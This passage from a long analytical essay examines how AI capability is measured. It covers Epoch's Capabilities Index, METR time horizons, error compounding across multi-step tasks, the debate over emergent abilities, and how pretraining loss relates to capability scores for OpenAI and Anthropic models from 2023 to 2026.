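an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50%. With an α of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%, so these two models are three units apart.

Solving the equation for capability shows where the spacing comes from:

C − D = (1/α) · ln(score/(1 − score))

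The logarithm is the log-odds from the earlier table. On this scale, scores of 90%, 95% and 97.5% on one benchmark are almost evenly spaced because the curve is logistic. With a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the same scores would show a slowdown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, tried both shapes, and according to Lewis they fitted equally well, with R² values (the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for) of 0.864 and 0.868.

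The zero and the size of a unit are also conventions, since an interval scale can have any zero and any unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas an earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7. Epoch's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless by themselves, but it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

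Lewis thinks that claim has the same weakness as saying that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145. Those steps are equal because the test's designers defined them that way. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the later advance impressed many people less. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the improvement less noticeable, or that there was too little data on early models. Lewis answers that there was never a reason to expect the units to match people's impressions.

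Lewis expects that a different curve would change the distances between neighbouring models but leave the long-run trend much the same. A more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, after shifting and stretching. On any test, whether of science, coding or mathematics, a rise from 27% to 50% must then represent as much progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. If analysts let the shapes differ, as in Mokken scaling, they can recover only the order of the models.

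### Time horizons and the 719-minute model

METR's time horizon looks like a better candidate, because minutes are a real unit with a true zero. The earlier essay on the y-axis problem counted it among the few natural metrics. METR uses a logistic curve as well:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

P(success) is the probability that a model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which that probability is 50%. The parameter α sets how quickly the probability falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and an α of 1, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. The equation is almost the same as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers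 it from models' scores.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also considers a curve in which success decays exponentially as tasks get longer. For a horizon of 60 minutes, that curve gives an 84% chance of success on the 15-minute task but only 6% on the four-hour one. The two curves agree at the horizon and differ most on long tasks, where there is the least data.

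Capability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady rise in capability appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the pace since reasoning models appeared, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, which is about a sevenfold increase. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the curve on METR's are therefore largely the same data on different axes. The same difference appears in METR's figures without the ECI. In Epoch AI's table of the older estimates, GPT-4 has an average score of 36% and a horizon of 5 minutes, while GPT-5 has 70% and 137 minutes, so GPT-5 is about twice as good by average score and 26 times as good by horizon.

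Lewis shows that treating minutes as a direct measure of capability gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That one version change added 426 minutes, which would be more than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Second Thoughts puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds. On the ECI, the step is 5 points in Epoch AI's data, about a sixth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

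The size of that step is doubtful because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Lewis also notes that on the 80% horizon the gain was only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the oddity doesn't depend on that estimate. In any series that more than doubles from one model to the next, each step is larger than all the previous ones together. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also more than a doubling, and METR measured those models more precisely.

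Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons comes from people. The time someone needs for a problem rises very steeply as the problem gets harder for them. An adult can recall a multiplication table faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student could answer in an hour. Few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then horizons that double at a steady rate reflect ability that rises linearly. Lewis doesn't insist on this reading, because employers pay for labour by the hour and time may be the more useful measure.

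Statisticians have since tested how evenly METR's clock is spaced. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve f:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b·f(log t)

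Here a is the model's ability and b is a steepness that all models share. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes 2. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The new fits also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

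This confirms Lewis's suspicion that equal multiples of the horizon need not be equal gains. But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability values, a. After rescaling, these almost exactly matched the horizons from the straight-line method on a logarithmic axis. METR's chart may therefore fairly represent ability on its own software tasks, even where the horizons it gives in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They take for granted the other link in Lewis's chain, that ability on those tasks tracks ability in general.

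Lewis prefers narrower questions and economic evidence. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, though it doesn't measure the model's capability. A reader of the essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on its trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over scales matters most for an apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Because two organisations built these measures in different ways, their agreement appears to confirm the acceleration, but Lewis argues that both measures may share the same flaw.

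For time horizons, the suspected flaw is where METR's task sets meet. Roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks are single programming steps, and most of the others are longer jobs that combine many steps. A model has to get nearly every step right to finish a long job, so a small difference in ability should change the odds of success more on long jobs than on single steps. Suppose models gain one unit of ability every year, which raises their log-odds of success by 1 a year on the short tasks and by 1.5 on the long ones. An analyst who fits one curve across both sets will see progress speed up by half as models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even though their ability is still growing at the same rate. Lewis finds that scores did begin to climb faster at about the 25% mark, where the tasks change from one set to the other.

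Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. When Lewis edited the results so that it passed all of them, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%, because perfect results on the easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper and the steeper curve crosses 50% sooner. This drop is evidence that a single curve doesn't fit both the easy and the hard tasks well.

Lewis's argument about the ECI concerns the kinds of tests it includes. A test that separates models more sharply need not distort the index, because each benchmark has its own discrimination parameter, α. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where the new reasoning models were strongest. The new benchmarks had an average discrimination about 1.5 times that of the older ones. If new tests favour the skills that models are gaining fastest, the meaning of "general capability"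 shifts towards those skills, and models seem to improve faster. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the tests differ in kind. Its refit of the index found four separate dimensions, one of which, "Legacy QA", was distinct from both scientific reasoning and work as an agent.

Epoch has tested whether the bend is more than chance. Its original analysis covered 149 models, 17 of which set a new record. A line with one bend fitted those records better than a straight line, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility, and it also fitted better in 80 to 90% of randomly resampled datasets. The speed-up was probably between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. This is decent evidence that the index bends, but a distortion in the index would produce the same result.

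Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a set date, by fitting each one to early data and checking how well it predicted the results of later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and scores on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The first three accelerated. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

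Epoch also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, and its broad conclusions held under all four. One method filled in the days between record-setting models, which prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress. Lewis raises this problem about rankings. If a company released one big improvement as 100 small ones, a chart of ranks would show 100 steps up instead of one.

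WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and Epoch and Lewis explain this differently. Epoch notes that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a low α, so the suspected distortion should be absent there, as it was. The mathematics index does not settle the question either. Only one of its main tests dates from before 2024, and that test has a lower α than the newer ones. Lewis thinks the bend is milder in this index than in the ECI, but admits that the theory's prediction may have influenced this reading.

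### What remains undecided

Lewis calls the artefact explanation far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may distinguish better between models, and the ECI may correct for that as intended. Most of the models tested may also be recent, with scores near 150. They would then score near the maximum on much easier benchmarks and near zero on much harder ones, which could make both kinds look less discriminating than they are. Lewis didn't refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because with so little data a real trend might vanish along with a false one.

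Nguyen and Fithian's work doesn't settle this either, because they gave every task the same steepness, and Lewis's explanation depends on long tasks being steeper than short ones. Their ability estimates do follow METR's original chart closely, which is reassuring about its overall shape.

METR's own revision offers mixed evidence. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and that it supported the faster pace since 2024, which the original data had only hinted at with six models. This is evidence of a real change, since the trend held when the tasks changed. But the added tasks were long, the kind Lewis suspects of exaggerating progress.

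The date and cause of the change are also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and finds several models without built-in chain-of-thought reasoning on the faster line. Epoch's first estimate for the ECI gave a range from March 2023 to August 2024, which also ends before o1-preview. But that estimate required the two lines to meet at the bend, which would tend to place the bend too early if ability jumped suddenly in September. In a later report, Epoch allowed for a jump and found one, but it cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more RL, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning.

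A fixed set of tests that measure equally precisely at every level of ability, and that models from both 2023 and 2026 have taken, would help to distinguish a real acceleration from a distortion in the measurement. Epoch says that too few benchmarks span enough generations of models, which limited its analysis. It also warns, much as Ord does about benchmarks in general, that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

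## How small changes in error become large or small changes in ability

Loss falls along a smooth curve, but the abilities that depend on it need not grow smoothly. Suppose an agent has to get all 50 steps of a job right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. At 90% accuracy per step, it finishes the job 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99%, it finishes 60% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of nine points, but a customer who wants the whole job done would see the agent go from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

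### Errors that multiply

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic into a formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a job of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. The number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete a job of about 7 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99% accuracy per step the job can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. Once accuracy is high, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate. The table shows how little accuracy has to rise for the length to double.

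| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | | 8 |
| 95.8% | 4.1 | 16 |
| 97.9% | 2.1 | 32 |
| 98.9% | 1.1 | 64 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 128 |

When the length of job a model can complete doubles steadily, each gain in accuracy per step is about half the last, so someone who tracks only accuracy may conclude that progress is petering out. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests give an illusion of slowing progress. This only partly answers Ord's complaint about poor returns to scale, because the formula converts a gain in accuracy into a gain in length but can't predict whether the next gain in accuracy will come or what resources it will require.

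The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a job and that a single mistake ruins it. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so nearly any mistake would be one of execution.

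Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went longer without a mistake, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though each family had at most four sizes.

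Accuracy fell as the job went on partly because the models imitated their own mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record well when it contained no errors, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before each answer were not affected by the errors.

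In a separate test, the researchers looked for the longest sum a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, it would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. GPT-5 could handle a sum 18 times as long as Gemini could, but a test of single steps would need thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

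The other assumption, that every mistake is fatal, doesn't hold for much real work. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its effective accuracy is 99%, so it finishes the 50-step job about 60% of the time. An agent that gets better at checking its work can therefore do much better on long jobs even if its first-attempt accuracy doesn't change.

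### Ord's half-life for agents

Real jobs rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead. He starts from METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then decays with the length of the task in the same way as a radioactive substance:

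S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which in this model is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and 0.4% on an eight-hour one.

If a developer halves the agent's failure rate, its half-life becomes two hours and its chance of completing the eight-hour task rises about 16-fold, to 6%. The same improvement raises its chance on a five-minute task from 94% to 97%. People who use the agent for short tasks might not notice the change, and it would still fail too often to be useful for a full day's work. Two more halvings of the failure rate would raise its chance on the eight-hour task to 50%.

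The model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

Ord found that this curve fitted the results of six agents roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he ran no formal test. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve didn't fit people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

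In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The extra number, k, describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. The rate rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1, in which case an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More powerful models failed less at every stage, but k didn't improve with model size.

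Ord changed his mind within two weeks, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the middle, for example for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1.

| Curve | Success on an eight-hour task | The same after the horizon doubles | Longest task with 99% success |
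|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.4% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 11% | 20% | 36 seconds |

METR's data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the logistic curve another seven. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that reliability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for models as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which none of these curves captures. With a one-hour half-life, the success rate on Ord's curve would drop from 98% to 71% over that range.

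Hamilton's conclusion about falling failure rates has a further problem, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but half the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Its average success is 45% on one-hour tasks and 12.5% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 45% at one hour would give 0.2% at eight. The averages therefore make the failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

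Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, including all of Hamilton's, and any logistic curve like METR's with a slope of 1 or less. A curve of either type, however precisely measured, can't even rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish a constant rate from a rising one. If the rate is constant, an agent's chance of completing a task twice equals its chance of completing one task that is twice as long, because it has to avoid failure for the same total time. If the rate rises during a task, two short runs are more likely to succeed than one run of the same total length, so two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long.

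Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of results. The equivalent length was not clearly more than double the original length for any model, so the repeated runs don't support a falling failure rate. Among the leading models, the typical estimate was about 1.3 times the original length in the older set and 1.4 times in the newer one, which suggests a rising rate. The result held for the five leading models in the older set when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had successfully timed people, excluding the 29% for which METR had relied on an expert's time estimate.

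Even the clearer result has two possible explanations. Agents may make errors more often as they get further into a task, as most models did in the running-sum experiment, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents by more than the extra time would explain. Only results for the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations, and METR's data don't include any.

Ord's model therefore helps show how a modest cut in failures can greatly improve success on long tasks, but it predicts exact success rates on those tasks poorly. On all three curves in the table, doubling an agent's horizon changes its success rate far more on tasks near or beyond that horizon than on very short ones.

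### Sudden abilities and how tests are scored

The same multiplication accounts for part of a long dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of cases. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

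When a model's score stays flat as it grows, the cause may be that even the largest version is too small, rather than a limit of the method. In 2020, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause and proposed trying another. Google's PaLM later kept the same general design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

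In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smoother measures show steady change. For example, a five-digit answer to a sum may count only if every digit is right. If accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. On a test of only 20 such sums, a model whose true score is 3% will score zero more than half the time.

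Wei and colleagues had considered this possibility. On six of the tasks where scores seemed to jump, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted that all-or-nothing scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain why multiple-choice scores can also hide smooth change. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed every question through the stages of scoring. A model first gives the right option some probability out of all the text it might write. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to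 1. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is marked right or wrong.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first of these probabilities rose reliably with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of them, and turning the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened it further.

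The link weakens because the wrong options also change with scale. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and a tempting wrong one 0.03. A larger model has learned more about the subject and gives them 0.06 and 0.09. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 1.1, a large improvement, but the right option still has only 40% of the two options' combined probability, so the model still answers wrongly. A smoother score doesn't necessarily help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, but it restored almost none of the link because it too depends on the wrong options.

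### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies from throughout training on 12 tasks (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). When they plotted scores against loss instead of model size, all three models fell on the same curve. On four of the tasks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, every model performed at chance until its loss dropped to about 2.2. Below that, scores rose gradually as loss fell.

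Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. They report that the turning point remained when they used smoother scoring. A small model trained for longer also gained the ability at the same loss as a large one, which gives some support to Pachocki's habit of tying abilities to levels of loss. But the loss of 2.2 applies to their training text, so it can't be compared with the losses that OpenAI measures on its code.

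Evidence has since accumulated that some jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies of a small model to add numbers, changing only the random starting conditions. It scored each copy by its worst loss on any single token, a measure with no pass mark, and the copies still split into two groups, one clearly better than the other. If a larger scale only put more copies in the better group, the average across many copies would rise smoothly, but a company that trains one very large model would see a model that either has the skill or lacks it.

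*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had allowed for such changes. It also finds that several continuous measures of a small model's output shift at the same time.

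Both explanations of sudden jumps in ability imply that a score stuck at chance is weak evidence that the next model will be stuck there too. If a jump comes from the scoring, the model was improving all along while its score stayed flat. If the jump is real, the model may have gained nothing on that task until it reached the threshold, but it was approaching the threshold as its loss fell.

### Experiments that hold the training data fixed

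These disputes leave open how closely loss and ability move together when researchers control everything else. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 saved copies of models and changed one ingredient of training at a time. For each one they compared its loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to nine benchmarks. The two followed a curve of this form:

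L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text and L_test are the two losses, E_text and E_test are the lowest losses models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the results. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, while changing the model's size or training settings made little or no difference. Replacing a transformer, the usual design, with a very different one called Mamba moved the curve only slightly.

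The Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, so a chart of its accuracy would have shown no learning. Yet its loss on the right answers fell along the predicted curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' work on multiple-choice scoring suggests an explanation, since a model can assign steadily more probability to the right answer without yet ranking it above the others.

*Small-Scale Experiments* builds on this result. The researchers trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters on one fixed collection of web pages, with many different training settings and, in some runs, randomly chosen designs. They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that on each benchmark, models with the same loss had similar scores, apart from some noise, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

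The relationship between loss and ability varied in shape across benchmarks, and models with lower loss were sometimes worse at a task. Models with equal loss can still have equal ability. A design that reaches every loss with less compute than another therefore also reaches the matching abilities with less compute, so researchers can compare the two designs by their loss. But the result doesn't let them predict how ability will change as loss falls further.

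The same work shows that testing too few training settings can hide a scaling curve. The smallest models were very sensitive to settings such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling curve. They saw a rough curve with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Someone who had stopped at four might have reported that scaling fails in small models.

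Both studies examined small models trained without RL, and GPT-3 was about 650 times larger than the largest model in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The dependence on data is likely to matter more for commercial models, because companies change their training text between generations.

Differences in method can also change whether models appear to be improving. Lourie and colleagues compared two earlier teams' results on ten tasks that both had used. On Commonsense QA, one team's models improved and then got worse, while the other's improved steadily. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences in method.

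### When a curve is informative

The 50-step job can show which flat stretches and jumps in scores deserve attention. The table gives the scores of seven invented generations of a model on two tests that require every step to be right. The model's accuracy per step rises with every generation.

| Accuracy per step | Score on a 10-step test | Score on a 50-step test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
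| 70% | 3% | below 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |

Accuracy per step improved most over the first four generations, even though their scores on the 50-step test stayed near zero. Over the next three generations, accuracy per step improved less, but scores on the 50-step test rose sharply. Meanwhile, progress on the 10-step test seemed to slow. A score near zero, near chance or near the maximum barely changes when a model improves, so a flat line there is not evidence of a plateau.

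A flat score in the middle of the range is much stronger evidence of stagnation. At 36% on the 50-step test, raising accuracy per step by only 0.2 points would raise the score by almost four points. If several generations in a row stayed at 36% on a large enough set of questions, their accuracy on those steps and their ability to repair mistakes would very probably have stalled. Their loss might still be falling, because they could be getting better at predicting other things.

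Likewise, a jump from 0.5% to 36% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to do something new. Researchers can check by scoring the individual steps, giving shorter versions of the same task, or recording the probability the model gave the right answer. If those measures had been rising steadily, the jump came from errors multiplying across steps. If they jumped too, the model has probably changed in a more fundamental way.

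Among base models trained on the same data, equal loss is good evidence of similar ability. A difference in loss is a reason to expect different scores only on tasks that are neither far too hard for the models nor so easy that they already score near the maximum. Loss is a weaker guide to ability after RL, because a model that learns to stop repeating its mistakes can finish much longer tasks while the loss of its base model stays the same.

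## What successive models from 2023 to 2026 show

Until late 2026, outsiders could see each new model's test scores but had to guess its loss. Jared Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, gave both companies' losses alongside a capability score for the same models. Anyone can now check, model by model, whether capability rose when loss fell.

### Loss and ability, model by model

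The capability score is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reports them. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese news report, gives matching numbers for the four older models.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
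| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores another 6.5 points above o1, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale RL. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

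GPT-4.5 is also the best evidence in the table that loss matters. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had the RL that taught o1 and o3 to reason at length, but GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher.

Anthropic's series goes back to its first Claude model. 机器之心 gives no AECI for the two oldest models.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
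| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
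| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models with no change in loss. Later training continued to add ability in 2026, when loss was also falling. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 then gained 4.8 points with a loss 0.011 lower. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

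Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public settings, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra means little. Comparisons between models from the same company look sound. Epoch AI's public index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures.

The loss columns need more care because readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. From mid-2024 to November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16% and that of Anthropic's by 15%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the percentages also depend on how predictable each company's test text is. The timing of the declines differs between the companies and is easier to compare.

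### The wall of 2024

Loss curves partly support the autumn 2024 headlines that scaling was over, though the reporters did not have those curves. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and GPT-4o was still at 0.904 fourteen months later. The Sonnet model that Anthropic released in October 2024 had the same loss as its predecessor.

Yet AECI rose by 15.5 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, one of the fastest rises in either table. By January 2025, Caputo had described companies turning from pretraining to reasoning at the time of use. The reports of a wall were right that new models had almost stopped getting better at predicting text, but wrong if they meant that models had stopped improving.

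GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level, at about 0.90. OpenAI had already trained a model with lower loss, so its loss did not level off at a floor. It probably chose a cheaper base model and put its effort into RL. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

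Even so, many users saw little progress. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, calls GPT-5 "uneventful". The launch changed nothing on an earlier draft list of what AI still lacked, but it did suggest one addition. GPT-5 could solve science problems at PhD level, yet by many reports it often chose wrongly when deciding for itself whether a question needed long reasoning.

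That disappointment is understandable if GPT-5 is compared with o3, which was less than four months old and scored only three points lower on Epoch's index. The improvement over GPT-4, however, was very large. Lee lists METR time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Between March 2023 and August 2025, the length of task OpenAI's best model could handle grew 45-fold, while the loss of its main models barely changed.

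### The fall in 2026

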